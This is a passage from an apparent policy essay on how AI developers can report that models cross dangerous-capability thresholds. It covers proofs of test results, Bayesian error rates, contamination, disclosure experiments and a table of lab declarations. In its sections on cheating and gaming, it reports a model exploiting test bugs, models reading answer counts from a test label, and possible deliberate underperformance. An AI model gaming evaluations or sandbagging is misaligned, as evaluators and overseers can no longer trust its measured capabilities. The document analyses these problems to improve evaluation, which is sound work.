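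A proven "yes" can still mislead. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to answer them, which is why Trask and colleagues kept their questions secret. It could also test many versions and announce only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer had privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. If each of 27 versions had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. A public log of every run, including failures, can prevent this selective reporting.

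The test also has to measure the capability named in the announcement. It is fairly easy to build a proof for a multiple-choice test on computer security, but a good score on that test is weak evidence that a model can break into the hardened systems described in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### How repeated questions leak

Even a perfect device can reveal a model's score almost exactly if the receiver can keep asking questions. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver can choose each pass mark after hearing the previous answer. The receiver asks whether the score is at least 0.5 and hears "yes", then tries 0.75 and hears "no", then 0.625 and hears "yes", each time choosing the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves that range, so seven answers narrow it to 1/128 of the scale, between about 0.695 and 0.703.

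If the two sides fix seven pass marks in advance, the answers can only place the score in one of eight bands. With evenly spaced marks, each band is 1/8 of the scale wide, or 16 times as wide as the range above. The seven answers then leak at most three bits instead of seven. The two sides therefore need to agree on both the pass marks and the number of questions before the test begins.

Even repeating the same question can leak information if the test uses new problems each time. Suppose a test has 100 problems and a pass mark of 60. A model that solves 62% of such problems in the long run passes about 70% of the time, while one that solves 70% passes about 99% of the time. After enough repetitions, the receiver can estimate the model's score from how often it passes. The owner can avoid this by allowing only one test, or by having the device combine a fixed number of tests into one answer.

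In Trask and colleagues' system, nothing runs until both sides approve it, so the owner can refuse further questions. But the receiver may treat a refusal as bad news, like any other silence, unless the two sides agreed beforehand to allow only one question. The agreement should also cover slightly altered versions of the model, or the receiver could ask one question about each of seven nearly identical copies.

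## Testing a model against the line

A cryptographic proof can establish that a model scored 60% on a test. Someone still has to decide whether that score means the model has reached the threshold, and that decision can be wrong.

### From a definition to a verdict

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Testing this directly would mean attacking real critical systems, so OpenAI instead tested Astra with public and private automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

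OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks of component skills, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and expert-led assessments in which Astra had to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas, because the threshold's definition requires the model to work without help. They found that their first copy of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections, so they had Astra try again on the official release.

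OpenAI's experts saw Astra succeed against hardened software, but Irregular, an outside company that ran its own tests, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Success is stronger evidence than failure here, since a model may fail only because it lacks time or tools, and OpenAI treats all its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. But no test covered "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far success on a few targets would apply to others.

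In biology, OpenAI gives each test its own pass mark, which it calls an indicative threshold. For most of its tests of High capability, the threshold is the score an expert in the top fifth would reach. Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat it as High. Astra passed one of the three only because OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as correct, reasoning that a model may know what it declines to say.

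The rule for combining tests matters as much as the individual pass marks. Suppose each of four tests passes 90% of capable models and 20% of the rest, and their errors are independent. If one pass is enough for a "yes", 59% of the models that lack the capability will get a "yes". If a model must pass all four, 34% of capable models will get a "no". Requiring at least three passes correctly identifies 95% of capable models and wrongly flags only 3% of the others. In practice, similar tests tend to be wrong about the same models, so combining them helps less, and if all four always made the same errors, they would be no better than one.

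Under OpenAI's policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### What "yes" means when tests make mistakes

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The developer's testing leads to a "yes" for 90% of models that have the capability and, wrongly, for 20% of those that don't. (These rates are invented.) After a "yes", the chance that the model is capable is

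(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66.

The numerator is the share of all models that are capable and get a "yes", and the denominator is the share that get a "yes" whether or not they are capable. About one "yes" in three is therefore wrong, even though the testing correctly identifies nine in ten capable models.

A developer that worries more about missing a dangerous model can use a more cautious rule and announce that it "cannot rule out" the capability. Suppose this rule flags 99% of capable models and 50% of the others. The same calculation gives

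(0.3 × 0.99) / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.297 / 0.647 = 0.46.

| Announcement | Capable models flagged | Other models flagged | Chance of capability if flagged | Chance of capability if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Meets the threshold" | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| "Cannot rule out" | 99% | 50% | 46% | 0.8% |

The cautious rule makes a flag less informative and the absence of a flag more reassuring. Out of 1,000 models, it catches 27 more of the capable ones and wrongly flags 210 more of the others, about eight extra false alarms for each extra catch. It is the better rule if missing a capable model does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the harm is a catastrophe and a false alarm causes a few weeks' delay. But a sender that wants to prove its model's strength should avoid the cautious rule. A receiver that acts only when a model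 is at least 50% likely to be capable would respond to "meets the threshold" and ignore "cannot rule out".

The meaning of "cannot rule out" also depends on whether the developer could have made a stronger claim. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the phrase about Astra based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, a few weeks before it concluded that the model met the threshold. "Meets" was not yet an option at that stage, so the 46% in the example is the right kind of figure.

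Suppose the developer has finished testing and could have announced "meets the threshold", but still says only "cannot rule out". If the cautious rule would also flag every model that meets the threshold, 237 of the 1,000 models get only "cannot rule out", and 27 of those are capable. The chance of capability is then 11%, well below the 30% the reader started with. "Cannot rule out" is therefore evidence against the capability once testing is over, although it is evidence for it when testing has just begun.

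The reader's confidence after a result of "meets the threshold" also depends on their prior. That result raises a prior of 5% to only 19%, but it raises a prior of 80% to 95%. A developer therefore needs a more accurate test to announce a surprising capability than to confirm an expected one.

Test errors also weaken the pass marks that work when tests are perfect. The state that wants a concession could persuade a receiver with a bar of 0.7 by setting its mark at 0.4. If its test passes 90% of the systems above the mark and 20% of those below, a "yes" implies an average capability of only 0.64, and the receiver refuses. No other mark helps, because the average never gets above 0.68. If the state can halve the rate of false passes to 10%, a mark of 0.5 brings the average back to exactly 0.7, and the state wins its concession half the time instead of 60%. (Real tests err mostly on systems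 close to the mark, which does less damage than this.)

All of these calculations need error rates, which nobody has for the highest thresholds. To measure how often a test is wrong, a tester needs models whose true capability is known. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, so there are no earlier cases to check the method against. Readers have to estimate the error rates from what they know about the tests.

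### When the questions leak

ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks OpenAI used, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got the highest possible score. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the questions or their answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw but remembered a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

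Contamination makes a flag less reliable by raising the rate of false passes. If 60% of models without the capability pass instead of 20%, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the chance that a flagged model has the capability falls from 66% to 39%.

In response, OpenAI built a private version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period Astra's training data covers. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. This is good evidence that memory does not explain the whole result.

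A fresh test has weaknesses too. With only 20 questions, luck matters more, and a model that solves half of such problems in the long run could easily score from 30% to 70%. Outsiders can't inspect a private test, and the test is no longer fresh once its flaws appear in later training data. Developers will have to keep building new tests, and each one makes comparison with older models harder.

A test can also contain clues to its answers. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test's software how many answers were correct.

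### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR caught the model cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

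| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a policy had set a threshold at 50 hours. METR's usual method would have placed the model fairly confidently below it, while counting the cheating as success would have placed the model above it. If METR had discarded the cheating attempts, it could not have given either answer with confidence, because it would have had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

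None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also be able to do the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The choice should depend on what the threshold is about. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a researcher's job should not give credit for finding the answer key. If the question is whether a model can break into computer systems, some kinds of cheating are evidence that it can.

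METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires something close to fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A tester can reach a sound verdict with a poor measurement if the model is far enough from the line, but METR's figures would have been of little use for a model close to it.

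### When the test is too easy

A test is saturated when all the models tested score near the top. OpenAI retired two saturated tests it had used to identify High cyber capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests behind Astra's High rating.

A saturated test may still show that a model is above a low line, but it can't distinguish between models above that line. If every recent model gets full marks on a test built for High, models that have reached Critical pass it as often as models that haven't. A reader who thought a model had a 30% chance of being at Critical before seeing its score should still think so afterwards.

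When harder tests replace easier ones, developers must again decide where to set the pass mark. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level and wrote that setting a pass mark for each was difficult. It chose provisional marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. Human experts' scores are a natural reference point on an easier test, but when a capability threshold describes something few or no experts can do, the pass mark depends much more on opinion.

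### When the developer games the line

The errors described so far are accidental, but a developer that wants a particular result can also influence the test deliberately, for example by training its model for the kinds of question it expects. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to design a test when the party being tested can fake its input. One of its examples is carmakers' use of "defeat devices", which reduced emissions only during tests.

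In the model, a designer who shares the receiver's interests announces a test. An agent who always wants approval can fake its quality, at a cost that rises with the gap between the faked quality and the true one. The receiver sees the result and approves or rejects.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve only systems whose capability is at least 0.7. Approval is worth $1 million to a developer, and each 0.1 of overstatement costs $500,000, so no developer will overstate by more than 0.2. If the pass mark is 0.7, every system at 0.5 or above passes. If the regulator raises the mark to 0.9, developers with systems between 0.7 and 0.9 will overstate to reach it, but for those with systems below 0.7, doing so would cost more than approval is worth. The regulator then approves exactly the systems it wanted to.

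Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because developers of good systems correct for a deliberately strict mark by faking their results. They show that a test can't be optimal without it. But it is wasteful: in this example, the developer of a system at exactly 0.7 spends as much on reaching the mark as approval is worth.

If faking is cheaper, raising the mark is not enough. Suppose each 0.1 of overstatement costs $250,000, so that developers can afford to overstate by 0.4. Even with the mark at 1, the top of the scale, developers of systems from 0.6 upwards would fake a pass. The best test approves some systems between 0.6 and 0.7 at random, with a probability that rises from zero at 0.6 to 25% at 0.7. This chance of approval gives their developers just enough to lose that faking is no longer worth the money. The regulator wrongly approves about one in eight systems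 in that range, instead of all of them. At still lower costs, the regulator must also reject some good systems at random, and if faking is free, a test that developers can covertly manipulate is worthless.

A regulator would struggle to defend this kind of lottery. A stricter mark is probably more practical, together with measures that make faking harder, such as secret questions.

#### Why a third outcome helps

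The best design changes if the receiver can see how much faking took place. Suppose 30 of 100 systems are good, and the receiver approves a system if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Faking takes no money or effort, but the receiver can see how many bad systems a developer has disguised as good.

With an accurate pass/fail test, the developer disguises 30 bad systems so that they pass. The receiver knows this, but a system that passes is still as likely to be good as bad, so the receiver approves all 60 that pass. Like the judge who convicts 60 defendants, the receiver is no better off than without a test.

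With a middle grade added, the test gives "high" to 20 of the good systems, "middle" to the other 10 good ones and to 10 bad ones, and "low" to the remaining 60. If nobody fakes, the receiver approves "high" and "middle", 40 systems in all. The middle group, with 10 good systems and 10 bad, is only just good enough to approve. If the developer disguises even one bad system as good, bad systems outnumber good ones in that group and the receiver rejects all of it. The developer can still disguise 30 bad systems and get 20 of them into the "high" group, but that group then holds 40 systems, so the developer gets no more approvals than it would without faking. It therefore has no reason to fake, and the receiver approves 30 good systems and only 10 bad ones.

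Perez-Richet and Skreta call the threatened loss of the middle grade a devaluation. In their two-quality model, the best test has a continuous range of passing grades and gives the receiver at least half of what full information would, even when faking is free. In their numerical analysis, a test with three grades delivers at least 80% of the value of that best test. A yes-or-no result gives up a useful deterrent to faking unless the receiver can bind itself to reject anyone caught, in which case it doesn't need the extra grade.

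These results assume that the developer wants to look capable. When a "yes" brings safety duties, the developer may want to look less capable, and the stricter mark is then a lower one. A regulator worried about capabilities of 0.7 should start asking for safeguards at perhaps 0.5. A developer, or the model itself, may also underperform on purpose. If a model does so, OpenAI's policy calls for testing that overcomes the underperformance or for a conservative upper bound on the model's results, which is another reason to flag models that fall short of the line.

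### What to publish beside the answer

A tester can publish most of what a reader needs to weigh a "yes" without revealing much about the model's exact ability, because most of that information is about the test. The tester should state which part of the definition the model met, which version of the model was tested, and with what tools and safeguards. OpenAI noted, for instance, that its published Astra results reflect a special level of access, not the default product. If the tests cover only part of the definition, the tester should say what they leave out.

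The tester should also estimate how likely its verdict is to be wrong. A statement such as "We think there is a 66% chance that this model is capable" discloses no score, and it would keep readers from confusing "cannot rule out" with "meets the threshold." The tester should report whether another reasonable scoring choice, such as a different way of counting refusals or cheating, would have changed the verdict. It should do the same for tests it retired since the last model and for any sign that the questions had leaked.

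METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows how briefly a result can be reported. In its summary, METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A reader can see that the model would fall well below a ten-hour threshold and that a three-hour threshold would be too close to call. If the developer considers the estimate too revealing, the tester can report only how far the range lies from the threshold, for example "well below" or "too close to call", the second of which a yes-or-no answer can't express.

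Readers also need to know who could have stopped the tester from publishing. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review. But it added that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

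## Foreseeing how an audience will read a coarse label

The calculations so far assume that receivers draw the right conclusion from a coarse statement. They should expect 0.7 after a "yes" at a pass mark of 0.4 that the sender fixed before testing, but only 0.4 if the sender chose the words "at least 0.4" after seeing the result.

Experimenters can test whether people notice this difference, because they know the truth and can compare it with what people guess.

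### Too little suspicion of silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling with a game. The sender sees a secret number and either reveals it or says nothing, and the receiver guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is high, and the receiver earns more when it is accurate. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended on how lenient they expected receivers to be, and these expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

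In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) used a version of this game as half of an experiment with 158 people in Munich. Each participant was either a sender or a receiver for all 15 rounds and had a random partner each time. In every round, the sender saw a level from 0 to 5, all equally likely. In this half, which had 78 participants, the sender could only reveal the exact level or stay silent.

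Senders at levels 0 and 1 almost never disclosed, those at 2 disclosed 40% of the time, and those at 3 or above did so more than 80% of the time. If unravelling had been complete, only senders at level 0 would have stayed silent. When a sender stayed silent, the true level averaged about 1.25, and receivers guessed about 1.65. Their guess was below 2.5, the average of all levels, so they did hold silence against the sender, but not as much as they should have.

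A receiver who followed the theory and guessed 0 after every silence would have been further from the true value than the average guess was. Because some receivers are lenient, senders with middling news also stay silent, so silence no longer always means the worst news. A sensible reader therefore has to consider how other readers will react as well as what the sender wants.

Field studies that Deversi and colleagues cite found that firms similarly withhold unfavourable information. Mathios (2000) found that makers of fatty salad dressings did not volunteer the fat content, and film studios tend not to show weak films to critics before release. Three older experiments did reach full unravelling after enough rounds, but they had several receivers and used auctions, so something other than growing suspicion may explain the result.

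### Taking "at least" at face value

In the other half of the Munich experiment, with 80 participants, the sender could give any range that contained the true level. A sender whose true level was 2 could say "2 to 5", which is the same as "at least 2". A suspicious receiver guesses 2. A receiver who doesn't ask why the sender chose that range guesses the middle, 3.5.

Senders took advantage of this. When the true level was 2 or higher, their most common message was a range from that level to the top of the scale. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and exact middle of the range. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and 43% as naive, based on how often each person guessed the middle across both halves of the experiment.

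The last two rows of the table cover only cases where the sender gave a range or stayed silent. They show where the true level and the guess fell within the levels still possible, on a scale from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.

| | Exact level or silence | Any range or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed something | 51.5% | 75% |
| Average guess | 2.66 | 2.85 |
| Position of the truth | 0.25 | 0.13 |
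| Position of the guess | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The difference between the two average guesses could be due to chance. But in both versions, receivers clearly overestimated senders who were vague or silent.

Letting senders report ranges helps sophisticated readers and hurts naive ones. More senders disclose something, and a sophisticated reader can work out the level from the bottom of the range. A naive reader does better when senders must give the exact level or stay silent, because fewer messages can mislead. In the model behind the experiment, if 43% of readers are naive, the average squared error is 0.99 with ranges and 0.66 without them, compared with 2.92 if nobody discloses anything.

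The experiment supports the model most clearly for naive readers, whose guesses were about a quarter of a level closer to the truth when senders had to be exact. For all readers together, the improvement was only 0.06 of a level, which could be due to chance. It rose to a statistically significant 0.16 when Deversi and colleagues looked only at senders who followed their best strategy, which excluded, for example, the few who drew a 5 and kept quiet about it.

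Some certifiers already guard against this kind of vagueness. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main tester of consumer products, doesn't let companies advertise a grade such as "very good" without the exact mark beside it. The same rule would defeat the purpose of a coarse label for an AI developer that wants to keep the exact mark secret.

The developer can instead fix its line in advance and publish it. Guessing the middle of the range is a mistake only if the developer chose the range after seeing the result. If it fixed the line at 2 beforehand, a "yes" implies an average of 3.5, so the naive reader guesses correctly.

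Sophisticated readers may then doubt the commitment and keep guessing the bottom of the range. Suppose 57% of receivers are such doubters. If the state sets its pass mark at 0.4, only the other 43% concede after a "yes", so it wins a concession 0.6 × 0.43, or 26%, of the time. If it sets the mark at 0.7, even the doubters concede after a "yes", and it wins a concession 30% of the time. The stricter mark is better whenever more than half of receivers are doubters. The true share is probably lower than 57% if the rule is public, since the doubters in the experiment had good reason to be suspicious.

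### Whether people respond to commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how firmly the sender was bound to its rule. They had 384 New York University students play 25 rounds each.

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for correctly guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Before the draw, the sender publishes a rule stating what it will report for each colour. In some groups, this rule always determined the message. In others, it did so only 80% or 20% of the time, and otherwise the sender secretly chose the message after seeing the ball. In half of the groups, the sender could lie about the colour. In the rest, it could only tell the truth or send a blank message.

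With full commitment, this is the prosecutor's problem with different numbers. If the sender can lie, its best rule is to report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and if it can't, its best rule is to send a blank in those same cases. After either message, the receiver thinks red and blue are equally likely, so in theory the two rules convey the same amount of information.

Fréchette and colleagues measured this information by how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses would follow the true colour, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right).

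| How often the published rule applies | Lies possible: theory | Lies possible: observed | Lies impossible: theory | Lies impossible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't, but both effects were weaker than predicted.

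Receivers also relied more on the published rule when senders were more firmly committed to it. In the groups where senders could lie, receivers who heard "red" guessed red more often when the rule, if followed, made red the likelier colour than when it made red the less likely one. The difference was 40 percentage points with full commitment, but only 6 points when the rule applied only 20% of the time. This is encouraging for developers that can bind themselves to a rule, but it also suggests that announcing a rule the developer can easily abandon will not impress many people.

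The largest departure from theory is in the bottom row. With full commitment, messages conveyed more than twice as much information when lies were impossible as when they were possible. Senders caused most of this gap, because some behaved as if they could not commit. They published dishonest rules when they could lie and revealed everything when they couldn't. Receivers responded similarly to a blank and to a possibly false "red" when both implied the same chance of a red ball.

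A large developer should understand commitment better than these students did. Still, the result is a reason to prefer evidence that can't be faked, such as a signed test result, to a promised rule, even though the theory treats the two as equally good.

Receivers differed in how much persuading they needed. Most guessed red once the chance of red passed a personal threshold, which was not always 50%. A rule that leaves receivers at exactly 50% therefore persuades only some of them, and senders in this experiment would have earned more by being more honest than the theory recommends. This is another reason to err on the strict side when the audience's thresholds are unknown.

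Readers tend to be too trusting when nothing binds the sender. Fréchette and colleagues cite a cheap-talk experiment by Cai and Wang (2006) in which senders revealed more of the truth than theory predicts and receivers believed too much of what they heard. Readers may therefore be slow to discount exact figures from a developer that has a reason to exaggerate.

### What broad bond grades had hidden

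Professional investors resemble governments and AI developers more closely than students do. In April 1982 the rating agency Moody's divided most of its bond grades into three, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. It changed all the ratings at once, without warning, and the borrowers' finances did not change with them. Any reaction in prices therefore came from the finer labels.

Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that bonds gained value if their new grade was better than investors had expected, and lost value if it was worse. The total value of the companies did not change, because share prices moved in the opposite direction. (Shareholders keep the gains from a risky business while lenders bear part of the losses, so news that a company is safer shifts value from shareholders to lenders.)

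Bond investors employ analysts and read company accounts, yet the broad grades had left out information that these investors didn't have. Even a well-informed rival can therefore miss useful information when a label is coarse, and finer bands would reveal some of it.

Prices moved both up and down, which suggests that investors had not assumed the worst about every borrower in a broad grade. If they had, nearly all of the surprises would have been good. They were right not to assume the worst, because Moody's set the grades and borrowers could not choose a flattering range. These professional investors thus seem to have read a certifier's bands roughly as theory says they should, but this doesn't tell us whether they would be suspicious enough of ranges that borrowers chose themselves.

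### How the graded parties respond

In laboratory experiments, each sender's quality is assigned at random. But a real company can improve its product to earn a label, pressure the grader to be lenient, or leave the market, and these responses change what the label means.

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants displayed in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The grades became a standard example of a simple label that works.

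Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute that grading caused the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. They ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. Their objection to the illness finding is convincing, but it doesn't rule out that diners responded to the grades.

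Restaurant inspection scores may rise because inspectors become more generous, even if kitchens get no cleaner. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners there could learn almost nothing from the grade. AI evaluators could come under similar pressure to score generously if narrowly failing a test would hurt a developer.

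Moving a threshold changes who benefits from it. In 2009 eBay replaced its badge for trusted sellers with one that was harder to earn. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold for the badge rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The table shows the quality buyers expect from three sellers if the badge is all they can see.

| Seller's quality | Buyers expect with the bar at 0.4 | Buyers expect with the bar at 0.7 |
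|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The middling seller loses its badge, and its apparent quality falls by half. The best seller no longer shares a label with middling ones, and the worst seller now shares the unbadged group with better sellers. A seller just below the new bar has the most to gain from improving, because a small improvement would raise buyers' expectations from 0.35 to 0.85, while a seller far below the bar has less reason to try.

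Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis (2023) study the eBay change in *Raising the Bar*. In earlier work on it, they found that more new sellers entered the markets where the stricter badge had the most effect, and that very good and very bad sellers made up a larger share of these newcomers. This fits the example, where sellers at both ends gain. A stricter threshold for AI could similarly make a weak developer look better, because some fairly strong competitors could no longer announce a "yes".

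Laboratory and field studies both find that senders hide bad news and that audiences often fail to infer it from their silence. The studies differ on how quickly audiences learn. Receivers in Munich became more suspicious within 15 rounds, whereas makers of fatty salad dressings still didn't disclose the fat content after people had been buying salad dressing for years. Feedback probably explains the difference. The experimenters revealed the true level after every round, but a shopper who never sees the fat content can't tell that silence was a bad sign.

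### Expert readers with little practice

None of these studies involved AI, and most of the people in them had less expertise and less at stake than a government or a rival developer. Expert readers should make smaller mistakes, partly because they have other information. Suppose a government knows nothing about a system and hears "at least 0.4" from a developer that chose its words after the test. If it reads the statement naively, it will expect 0.7 when it should expect 0.4. If its own intelligence had already put the system between 0.3 and 0.6, a naive reading would give 0.5, an error of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Intelligence reduces the error only if it is independent of the developer's claims, because a report based on the developer's earlier announcements would repeat any exaggeration in them.

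Rival developers also have the advantage of writing similar announcements themselves, and someone who has chosen a flattering threshold is more likely to recognise one. Deversi and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Schipper (2020) in which people played both sender and receiver and, in both roles, reasoned at a fairly high level about each other.

Experts still need practice, and they get little of it in AI. In the range version of the Munich experiment, guesses averaged 0.32 of the way up the possible range in the first five rounds and 0.19 in the last five. In the exact version, the average guess after a silence fell from 0.38 to 0.27. Receivers still guessed too high at every stage, despite learning the truth each time.

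A developer that announces three threshold results a year takes five years to announce 15, and its audience may never learn the exact capability behind any of them. The early rounds are therefore probably a better guide than the late ones to how people will read AI announcements. Readers who follow several developers will learn faster, as long as the developers use similar thresholds.

Readers of AI disclosures also have a harder task than the receivers in Munich, who knew that every sender wanted to look strong. A strong AI developer may want to look weaker, and a weak one stronger. An experiment by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) found that receivers do worse when senders' incentives form a cycle like this. Readers then can't safely guess the bottom of the range, because the developer may be hiding strength.

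A wide range can also come from uncertainty rather than an attempt to mislead. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol was wide because the measurement was poor, and a reader who assumed 5 hours would have misunderstood it. Deversi and colleagues warn that forcing a sender to be exact when it is unsure would make readers too confident. A developer can avoid this confusion by stating whether its range reflects uncertainty or a decision to withhold detail.

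Readers may not know that a disclosure leaves something out. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of a company that sells in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. Only investors who know about the Boston business can wonder why the company left it out. Similarly, if a developer announces that its model has passed a cybersecurity threshold and doesn't mention biology, only readers who know that it tests both will notice the gap. The developer could let everyone else notice it by publishing the list of domains it tests.

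Long technical documents may not solve the problem, even for experts. In another experiment, from 2019, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to disclose their number but let them present it as the sum of a long string of figures. Senders with low numbers used this trick, and it fooled some receivers because they overestimated their ability to add up the string. An analyst with a few hours to read a long safety report could make the same kind of mistake.

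Expert analysis can also get lost before it reaches the person who decides. An analyst may read "at least 0.4" with the right doubts, but a minister who hears only that the system "passed" may not have them. Investors and journalists get the same statement without an analyst's help. Since ranges suit sophisticated readers and exact figures suit naive ones, a developer should consider whose misreading would do the most damage before choosing a label.

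The developer could also test a draft of the label on 20 people similar to its intended readers, such as former officials, asking each what range of capability it implies and which level is most likely. If one reader in five would misunderstand the label, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Answers that cluster around two different levels, as the guesses in Munich did, would show that readers interpret the label differently. To avoid leaking the real result, the developer should run this test before it evaluates the model, with drafts for both a "yes" and a "no".

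## Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced that models had reached a threshold, might have reached one, or would soon reach one. They have usually published some evidence and a list of safeguards with these announcements, so readers have more to interpret than a one-line label.

### The record since May 2025

The table lists the main declarations. "Precautionary" means the developer treated a threshold as reached because it could not rule this out. "Expected" means the statement was about future models or progress.

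| Date | Developer and subject | Wording | Evidence published | Who checked | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, biological and similar weapons | Precautionary | A trial with human participants, expert tests | Anthropic; US and UK government testers saw the model before release | Activated its ASL-3 safeguards |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: coming models, biology | Expected | No scores | OpenAI, with advice from outside experts | Strengthened safeguards and testing |
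| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry | Precautionary | Scores on several biology tests | OpenAI; outside specialists tested the safeguards | Activated the safeguards for High |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biological and similar weapons | Early warning | A summary of results | Google DeepMind, with some outside testing | Added safeguards |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Precautionary | Benchmark scores | OpenAI, with some outside testing | Limited advanced cyber work to vetted users |
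| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5, novel biological and chemical weapons | Definite "no" | Test results in a system card | Anthropic | Released the model with safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra, cybersecurity | Precautionary | No scores | OpenAI, with outside tests to follow | Tightened controls and paused some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra, cybersecurity | Definite "yes" | Selected scores and descriptions of attacks | OpenAI; Irregular ran separate tests | Restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |
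| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic: speed of AI progress | Expected | None in the statement itself | Anthropic; METR had studied its internal data | Considered changing its safety policy |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic: speed of AI progress | "Yes", based on future models | None in the statement itself | As above | Promised a fuller report |

In the first entry, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) refers to a set of safeguards, not a level of ability. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. In one trial, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic thought this result was too close to its limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Readers therefore learned which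 safeguards Anthropic had applied, but could not tell whether the model had the ability.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about ChatGPT agent, treating it as High despite saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that its models were approaching this level, and it later cited that notice as the precedent for its warning about Astra.

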